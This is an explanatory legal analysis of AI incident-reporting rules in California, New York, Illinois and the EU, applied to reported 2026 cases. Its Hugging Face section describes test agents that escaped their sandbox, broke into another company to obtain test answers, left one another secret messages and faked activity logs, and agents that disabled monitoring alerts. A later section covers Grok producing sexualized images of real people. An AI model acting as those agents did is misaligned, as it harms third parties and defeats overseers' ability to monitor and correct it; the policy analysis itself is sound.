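The three state laws require a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident", but few misuses of a model qualify as one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
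- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically, and that only the rule on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft.

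Under the rules on model weights and loss of control, an incident must be reported even if it injures only one person, and the injury need not be serious. But financial loss counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, so it must exceed $1 billion.

The rule on catastrophic risk is slightly ambiguous. The more natural reading, which Arnold and Llerena adopt, is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties. But suppose a frontier model gives a user expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill hundreds, and the attack kills five. A prosecutor might argue that the catastrophic risk has materialized and that the five deaths are the resulting harm.

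### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The wording of a reporting deadline could matter as much as its length. If a developer's engineers see strong evidence on Monday that their model has injured someone, but take three weeks to confirm it, New York's 72 hours would probably start on that Monday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating, because SB 53 doesn't define "discovering".

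When a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, California and New York give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois has the same time limit for imminent danger.

The report can be very short. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. They don't ask how the developer detected the incident, how long it took to respond, or whether it had seen warning signs. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials need those details to judge how worrying an event is, and that agencies should have the power to demand them.

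### When misuse triggers a report

The clearest case is a user who gets expert-level help with a weapon and kills more than 50 people. The authorities would already know about the attack, but they might learn of the model's part in it from the report.

The rule on stolen weights has a lower threshold. If an attack injures one person, the developer probably has to report it if the criminal stole the developer's frontier model to carry it out, but probably doesn't if the criminal used an ordinary paid account.

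Most misuse, including most jailbreaks, is neither a loss of control nor an evasion of it, because the model still obeys its user. But the rule on loss of control fits a hijacked agent better than the clause on evading control, because the rule doesn't require the model itself to evade control. If an outsider took over a hospital's AI agent and a patient was injured, the hospital would have lost control of the agent in the ordinary sense.

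Misuse could also fall under the deception rule. A hacker might order an agent to hide its activity from the developer's monitoring systems. The model would then be deceiving its developer, and the rule doesn't require the deception to be the model's own idea. The developer would have to report this only if it also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A hacker who makes a harmful request sound innocent wouldn't trigger the rule, because the hacker would be doing the deceiving, not the model.

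A developer that bans a malicious user usually doesn't have to tell the state. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require developers to report bans, suspicious requests or failed attempts, even if the user spent months seeking help with a pathogen, as long as no critical safety incident has occurred.

The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", so there has to be a critical safety incident first. If a developer reads a user's plan to shoot people the next day, SB 53 doesn't require it to call the police, though it may decide to and other laws may require it.

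A large developer could bind itself to do more by promising in its frontier AI framework to tell the authorities about users it bans for seeking weapons help. A victim or a researcher can also report a critical safety incident, since California's reporting mechanism is open to the public. The state must review developers' reports, but it "may" review those from the public.

New York's original RAISE Act would have required more reports of misuse than California's law. Its list of safety incidents included unauthorized use of a frontier model, if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The case of a banned user who had made real progress toward a biological weapon might have met that test even if the user had not yet hurt anyone. The 2026 amendment replaced the list with California's.

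### The Hugging Face incident

The main incident to test these rules so far involved no malicious user. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its model-hosting platform. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

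According to the state's later complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, concluded that the law did not require one for the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement specifies which requirement the hack did not meet.

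Three of the four rules clearly do not apply, because nobody stole the weights, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the loss of control injured no one. The remaining rule, on deception, has three parts.

**Deception of the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. More evidence came in late August, after Snow had given the state's view. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is clearly a deceptive technique that subverts monitoring.

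**The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure the agents' hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether they would attack a real company or falsify records. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met. Mission Local's summary describes SB 53 as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exclusion sound wider than it is.

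Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest part to satisfy. They argue that an incident with little financial loss and no physical injury is far less severe than the mass harm in the definition.

There is also a reasonable argument that the incident had to be reported. The deception rule concerns risk, so it could apply even though there were no large losses in July. The agents carried out unsupervised cyberattacks and evaded control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together and falsified their records, which is evidence that a far more damaging attack is possible. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers doesn't show an ability to cause a billion dollars in damage, and that the deception itself has to demonstrate the added risk. After the METR findings, the case for reporting looks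 stronger than the state's brief explanation suggests, but a court could rule either way.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the event, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He did not argue that SB 53 covered it. His claim about SB 1047 is plausible, because the bill's list of safety incidents included a model's autonomous behavior and the critical failure of its controls, and the agents' escape fits both. But SB 1047 also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

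If a criminal had used a frontier model to do the same damage to Hugging Face, the incident would have been even further from the reporting threshold. The criminal would have been directing the agents, so nobody would have lost control of them, and the model might not have needed to deceive its developer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on two general laws:

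- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- The public-nuisance provisions address interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI thwarted the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

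OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on these claims.

None of these three accounts of the suit mentions SB 53. The state could still rely on it indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat the breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. But a claim that OpenAI failed to report the Hugging Face incident would be awkward for the state, since its Office of Emergency Services said in August that the incident was below the threshold.

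The general laws also let Bonta seek more kinds of remedy than SB 53 does. He wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the return of money it obtained improperly, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, though they can be much larger, up to $1 million per violation. Bonta also doesn't need to prove a risk of 51 casualties to show that a business practice was deceptive.

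When SB 53 passed, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warned developers in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that general laws, such as false advertising law, could still apply to what they publish under the act.

The general laws could also cover misuse by users. When Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, he said developers must ensure that their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", in testing or in use (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). "Enable" would include helping a human hacker, which the state definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out.

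But a lawsuit is a slow way to learn about incidents. Bonta's office got the figure of more than 80 only by investigating, months after the hack. A broader reporting duty would have given the state that information sooner, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

One episode in Bonta's complaint fits the deception rule better than the Hugging Face hack does. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside any test designed to elicit it. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents used deception and whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

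### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU sets a much lower threshold. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
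- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the definition, which does not list the ways the harm must happen. It covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, so it can include misuse in which the system worked as the user wanted. The word "indirectly" also supports including misuse, because misuse always involves a person between the model and the harm.

The entry on fundamental rights has no counterpart in the state laws. It could cover a privacy violation that causes no injury or financial loss, and the sexual images that users made with xAI's chatbot Grok might also count as a serious incident under it. But the entry requires a breach of obligations under EU law, so if a user's conduct breaks only a national criminal law, the incident has to qualify under another entry.

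Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for signatories, which run from the time they learn that their model was involved:

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
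| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final one within 60 days. The reports include the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the response and an analysis of the cause, which is much more than the short statement California requires.

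Under the Code, signatories should also look for incidents by consulting sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and make it easy for users and business customers to report problems. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter explains that companies must keep records in advance because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company learns of an incident. The same passage states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

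The two systems give different answers in many cases of misuse:

| Event | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A user releases a pathogen with expert-level help, killing 60 | Report | Report |
| The same attack kills five | Probably no report | Report |
| A hacker directs an agent that steals $5 million from a company | No report | Probably report, as a cyberattack |
| A fraud ring takes $1.2 billion from 40,000 victims over a year | No report | Probably report, as serious harm to property |
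| A developer bans a user who sought help with a weapon, and no harm follows | No report | No report |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No report, according to California | Probably report, as a cyberattack |

The EU answers depend on the provider knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Learning of the model's involvement is often the main obstacle to reporting. For example, a fraud victim rarely knows which model wrote the messages, and the provider may never hear of the loss.

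The EU rules also don't require a signatory to report banning a user if no harm resulted, because that isn't a serious incident. The signatory does have to consider what it learned when it next assesses the model's risks.

### What authorities have published

The public can't yet check how well the state reporting duty works. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about them starting January 1, 2027, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's first such report is due from January 1, 2028. In the EU, confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office.

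Until California publishes its first report, the main official information comes from public statements by Snow and others. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports would not prove that companies were breaking the law, because the definition is so narrow that there may have been nothing to report.

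California's figures could also become less complete. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with SB 53's reporting duty. New York has the same option but, unlike California, requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports.

Ziosi and colleagues say one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents. For now, much of the public record depends on what companies choose to disclose. Duball reports that by September 30, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models. The notices covered cases in which a model got past an organization's security controls, may have made an online service less available, or otherwise harmed a website or service. SB 53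 does not require developers to send such notices.

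## Whether the laws reach non-consensual sexual imagery: the Grok case

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform, to undress real women and children in photographs. Anyone could reply to a stranger's post with a request like "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would publish the altered picture in the same thread. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, while this was happening. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

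### What happened on X

xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit. Requests to undress people on X grew during December. On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand exploded. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times.

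Three organizations estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for AI Forensics, was the first large analysis. The Times made its own count and also reported one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period sampled | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
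| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | A Google AI model, with a manual check of 100 images | Two AI models, with a manual review of a selection | AI-assisted analysis, scaled up to all images Grok made |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualized images of women | Sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or sexual fluids |
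| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None given | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children |

None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. But consent was probably rare. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok, for pictures or anything else, came from someone other than the original poster.

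The estimate for children is the least certain. CCDH extrapolated from 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's category includes images of children in swimwear, not all of which would meet a legal definition of CSAM. Some images were much worse. Bouchaud describes Grok complying with a user's request for an explicitly sexual scene based on a teenager's photograph.

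### Whether the restrictions worked

On January 8 (January 9 in AI Forensics' timeline), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. In mid-January, X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

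These steps made sexualized images less common on X itself. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by January 13 and 14. The Times found that Grok had mostly stopped producing bikini pictures, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

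The best evidence on the following months comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The researchers collected two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27 and analyzed the roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image. They used an AI model to find cases where a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The model flagged 2,643 cases. After adding human annotation, the researchers estimated that there were about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations they analyzed. The abuse continued throughout the period, and nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

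That 3% isn't directly comparable with the January figures, because Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had asked Grok to sexualize. The true rate may also be a little higher, since 1,436 conversations had images that would no longer load, and X may have removed some of them. The January totals relied mainly on AI classifiers, so the gap between 2,643 and 1,500 is a reason for caution about them too.

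IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarizes a WIRED investigation. Researchers told WIRED that, by mid-2026, filters appeared to have reduced the use of Grok to undress real people in images. But WIRED still found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women on Grok's website. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had not shown its safeguards to be effective.

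### SB 53, element by element

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a frontier model, and one may not have made these pictures. A chatbot can use a large language model to interpret a request and a separate, smaller model to draw the image. If Grok worked this way and xAI trained the image model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the company could argue that no frontier model was responsible. That argument might fail, because "deployment" includes combining a model with other software. A frontier language model that processed the request and passed it on could still have contributed materially to the harm.

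If xAI loses that argument, the misuse would certainly count as foreseeable. AI Forensics stresses that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to get around any safeguard. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* calls sexual deepfakes a well-documented risk of generative AI. xAI's contribution is equally clear, since its model made the images and its sister company's platform published them.

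The images don't appear to meet the rest of the definition. Nobody has reported close to 51 deaths or physical injuries, and there is no evidence of $1 billion in property damage. Musk's company SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, but a company's legal bills are not property damage, and the sum is below $1 billion.

The images don't fit the list of conduct either. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) notes that X admitted to "lapses in safeguards", but a model doesn't escape its developer's control merely by doing something the developer failed to block.

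The case arguably meets only part of the clause on unsupervised crimes. A user typed the request, but Grok then made the picture and posted it without anyone checking it first, which is arguably conduct with "no meaningful human oversight". But the crime has to be murder, assault, extortion or theft, and producing CSAM, though a grave offense, is not on the list. A lawyer might argue that taking someone's photograph or likeness is theft, but theft ordinarily means depriving the owner of something, and the victim still has both.

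On the ordinary reading, sexual images made with Grok are not a catastrophic risk. xAI therefore didn't have to address them in its frontier AI framework, and its August 2025 framework did not track them. Generating the images in large numbers was not a critical safety incident either, because it caused no known bodily injury and the model did not deceive its developer. SB 53's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk also does not cover X's public assurance that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

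A small duty could still apply if xAI released a new or substantially modified frontier model after January 1. Its transparency report would then have had to list any ban on using the model to undress real people in images.

### Could psychological harm and one long incident change the result?

The text of SB 53 gives some support to the argument that psychological harm is a "serious injury". The reporting rules for stolen weights and loss of control require death or "bodily injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury", without "bodily". Courts often presume that a legislature intended different wording to have different meanings, and SB 53 requires them to read the act liberally.

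The facts would also support the argument, since millions of images are in circulation and the threshold of 51 seriously harmed people is low. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation and a sense of existential threat as well as immediate distress. MediaLaws lists anxiety and depression among the effects of sexual deepfakes.

However, the phrase appears right next to "death" in a definition that also lists nuclear weapons and murder, so a court might well conclude that the legislature meant physical harm. No court has considered the question, and a judge could decide it either way.

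Treating the images as a single incident is harder. The argument for doing so is that they had one cause. xAI added an editing tool without adequate safeguards, and one account on one platform produced the images in a little over a week. American courts often reason like this in insurance disputes, counting "occurrences" by their common cause rather than by the number of people hurt.

But the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft, and those words describe the Grok episode much better than "incident" does. Thousands of people also separately decided to abuse the tool. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users. A lawyer could define the incident more narrowly, as one thread or one picture that spread widely, but that incident would have too few victims. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 86% of the abusive conversations targeted a single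 person.

Winning both arguments would still not be enough, because a court that construes the law liberally can read a vague word such as "injury" broadly but can't add a fifth crime to the list.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect, and their identical definitions would have led to the same result. Images of children would have been a closer case under New York's original RAISE Act, which had no single-incident rule and whose crime clause covered any penal-law offense that requires intent. The prosecutor would still have had to show psychological harm to at least 100 people and persuade a court that the users' requests were not "meaningful human intervention".

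### Which Grok model the EU rules apply to

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no list of crimes and expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, so it looks far more likely to cover this imagery. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok case exposes EU digital enforcement pitfalls*, wrote during the scandal that the AI Act, the EU's platform law and national laws "theoretically all apply". But the AI Act's systemic risk rules apply only if several conditions are met, and xAI has an arguable case that most of them are not.

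xAI signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, so it presumably expected at least one of its models to qualify. The model that makes the pictures may not be one of them. If a single large model both chats and edits images, it is probably covered by the presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. A separate image model would need its own classification, and if it can only generate images, it might not be "general-purpose".

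AI Forensics proposes a way around the computing threshold. It argues that Grok's reach through X could decide its classification, since a picture made with Grok is one click away from more than 500 million users. The Act allows for this, because the criteria for designating a model below the threshold include its number of users. But popularity alone doesn't bring the extra duties, which apply to such a model only once the Commission designates it.

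When xAI added image editing in December, its duties for the underlying model may also not yet have applied, because providers have two more years to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025.

Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Yaşar discusses, covers models built into very large online platforms, which must already assess and reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's platform law. Providers of these models are presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Because the DSA covers gender-based violence and harm to minors, xAI can argue that the AI Act adds little to the DSA where Grok runs on X. However, a recital guides interpretation but isn't binding, and the presumption is hard to reconcile with Vergnolle's finding that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok.

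This creates a problem for the argument from reach, because distribution through X is both the best reason to call the risk systemic and the reason the DSA and the presumption apply. Neither applies to Grok's own app and website, which are not part of X and where AI Forensics found more explicit material. The AI Act would therefore matter most where fewer people see each image.

### Whether advanced capabilities caused the harm

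Even if the model carries systemic risk, its provider has to deal only with risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. xAI's best defense is that undressing someone in a photograph has not required such a model for years. Fontana and colleagues review studies of 20 "nudification" websites, 29 undressing apps and many freely downloadable models for making deepfakes. Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, before Grok could edit images.

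Under the strict reading of "specific", that history disqualifies this harm. Under the looser reading, a harm qualifies if advanced capabilities make it much worse, and this harm did get much worse. The Times reported that within a few days, Grok's output surpassed the collections on other deepfake sites.

But the *capabilities* must be shown to have made the difference, and Fontana and colleagues explain the change differently. They say that making and publishing such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single public reply. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, similarly told the Times that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform, which are mostly matters of product design.

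Grok's capabilities partly explain the abuse. Users could write a few casual words in any of several languages, refer to a picture earlier in the thread, and ask for changes to the pose, clothing or camera angle one at a time. A crude undressing app can't do all of this. But ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused WIRED's prompts, which suggests that Grok differed from them more in its safeguards than in its raw ability.

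Grok's reach through X helps satisfy two of the three conditions in Article 3(65), significant impact and spread at scale. It can't make up for the lack of the third, a link to high-impact capabilities, unless the Commission or a court lets a strong case on one condition offset a weak case on another.

Some official statements support a broad reading. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models describe systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". If a less advanced model can pose systemic risk because of its impact, it is odd to exclude a harm merely because less advanced models can cause it. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), representatives of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act also insisted that risks to fundamental rights "are systemic risks". But they wrote this after the Act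 had passed, and a court would give more weight to the text they had agreed on.

### What xAI agreed to when it signed

AI Forensics argues that xAI committed itself to more than the Act alone requires, because by signing the safety chapter it undertook to identify risks from CSAM and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). The group asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had done so, and to assess whether distribution through X gave Grok systemic risk.

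Its brief wrongly places the relevant words in Appendix 1.4 of the Code, with the four risks that every signatory must assess. They are among the examples in Appendix 1.1, which a signatory must consider but may then decide are not systemic.

Seck and Maier (2026), writing for the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, read the Code the same way. They say that NCII and CSAM are relevant risks for providers to consider, but regret that the Code leaves it "to their discretion" whether to assess and mitigate them.

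The events of January make it harder for xAI to use this discretion, because signatories must take account of what they learn from monitoring their models. The Grok images also have several of the characteristics that count toward a systemic risk: they spread fast, the number of victims grew with the number of users, and nobody can fully withdraw a picture once others have copied it. A signatory that still left NCII off its list would have to rely almost entirely on the point about capabilities.

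It could also dispute how many of the pictures were "intimate". In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, 54% involved a change into a sexualized outfit, and many involved both. AI Forensics objects to narrow definitions because a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, or without her hijab, can seriously harm her.

xAI has said little that bears directly on the dispute. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it allowed that the Act and the Code have "a portion that promotes AI safety" and attacked the rest, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). During the scandal, Musk put the responsibility on users: "Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. xAI's terms likewise state that users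 are responsible for what they make. That is no answer to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from the use of their models, whoever else is to blame.

### Whether the images were a serious incident

The duty to report serious incidents may be the strongest basis for applying the AI Act to the Grok images. It covers any provider of a model with systemic risk, and Article 55 doesn't limit it to risks the provider has listed. Even if xAI was entitled to treat non-consensual intimate imagery as a non-systemic risk, it could still have had to report what happened.

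The images could qualify in two ways. The first is by causing "serious harm to a person's health". The Act doesn't specify bodily harm or a minimum number of victims, so one victim's severe depression might be enough, although xAI would seldom learn of a diagnosis. The second is through a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The most likely source is data protection law, since a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data and MediaLaws notes that the law may apply if someone processes it without a legal basis. The EU's directive on violence against women, which makes it a crime to publish some sexual deepfakes, is less useful because member states have until 2027 to apply it.

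*Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the events as direct harm to people's rights and dignity. The entry is weak evidence here because its summary is AI-generated and the database uses its own definition of an incident.

By January 3, Musk was discussing illegal content made with Grok, so an initial report would have been due by about January 18 under the Code's 15-day deadline. It isn't publicly known whether xAI filed one.

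### What the AI Office has done

AI Forensics was right that the AI Office could look into xAI's compliance, but in January 2026 the office could not yet compel answers. Any fine would have to be for a breach of the Act, because breaking a commitment in the Code is not a separate offense. xAI's conduct under the Code could serve as evidence.

Mätzler does not name the recipients of the AI Office's August requests for information, so xAI may have been among them. The publicly known cases concern agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Euronews covered those incidents in October, nine months after the Grok scandal, under the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As of early December, the AI Office had announced no case against xAI over the images.

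The Commission acted under the DSA instead, opening a formal investigation of X on January 26. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to find out "how X has been assessing and mitigating the risks", according to Euronews. European Newsroom reported that she also told the European Parliament the Commission was considering an explicit ban on such images under the AI Act. Lawmakers later adopted such a ban.

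The ban doesn't show that the systemic risk rules exclude NCII, because a provider can have a duty to assess and reduce a risk even if no rule forbids the outcome altogether. But the Commission's choices suggest that it was unsure it could use those rules against this harm. It has not said publicly whether it considers NCII a systemic risk of Grok or any other model.

### The words that decide each case

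Under the state laws, only a longer list of conduct would bring in the Grok images. Lowering the casualty threshold would make no difference.

The EU could cover non-consensual sexual imagery without new legislation, since this would take only an official interpretation of "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Grok is a difficult case under that phrase. Models improved between the undressing apps of 2023 and the flood of images in January 2026, but the larger change was that xAI put a model on a platform where hundreds of millions of people were already posting photographs of themselves. The EU's definition considers that kind of reach only after a risk has been found to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

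## Laws that regulate synthetic sexual imagery directly

The strongest laws against images like those Grok made impose prohibitions, require content to be removed, or create liability to victims. None of them depends on how much computing power went into a model, and most apply even when there is only one victim. They differ in whom they bind and how early that person or company has to act.

| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | What it requires | Who enforces it |
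|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offense (US) | Anyone who publishes online | Knowingly publishing an intimate image without consent | Not publishing it | Federal prosecutors |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty (US) | Platforms for user content | A valid request about an image | Removal within 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission |
| AB 621 (California) | People who make and share the images, and those who help them | Sharing the image, or continuing to serve a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence | Stopping, and paying damages | Victims and public attorneys |
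| Digital Services Act (EU) | Very large platforms and search engines | Every year, and before risky new features | Assessing and reducing risks | European Commission |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Offering a tool for such images, or one with poor safeguards | Adequate safeguards, or staying off the market | National authorities and the AI Office |
| Creation offense (England and Wales) | Users | Making or requesting a fake intimate image | Not doing so | Police and prosecutors |
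| Online Safety Act (UK) | Platforms | Illegal content, and significant changes to the service | Assessing risks and removing content | Ofcom |

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, and its criminal offense took effect immediately. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes it as covering both real intimate images and "digital forgeries" (deepfakes). If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which the act expressly defines to include psychological and reputational harm. Prosecutors therefore don't have to establish that severe distress is an injury, a question SB 53 leaves open.

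The offense is to "knowingly publish" the image through an online service. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague in a private app and never shares it does not commit the offense. (Other federal laws already prohibit producing CSAM.) The offense is hard to apply to the Grok images because users requested them and Grok's account posted them. A prosecutor could argue that the user knowingly caused the publication. It would be harder to show that xAI knowingly published a particular image, since no employee saw it before it was posted.

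The act also requires platforms to remove images. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) quotes the definition of a covered platform as a service that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". X plainly meets this definition, but a chatbot's own website, where users make pictures in private, probably doesn't. However, the act separately covers sites whose regular business includes hosting non-consensual images.

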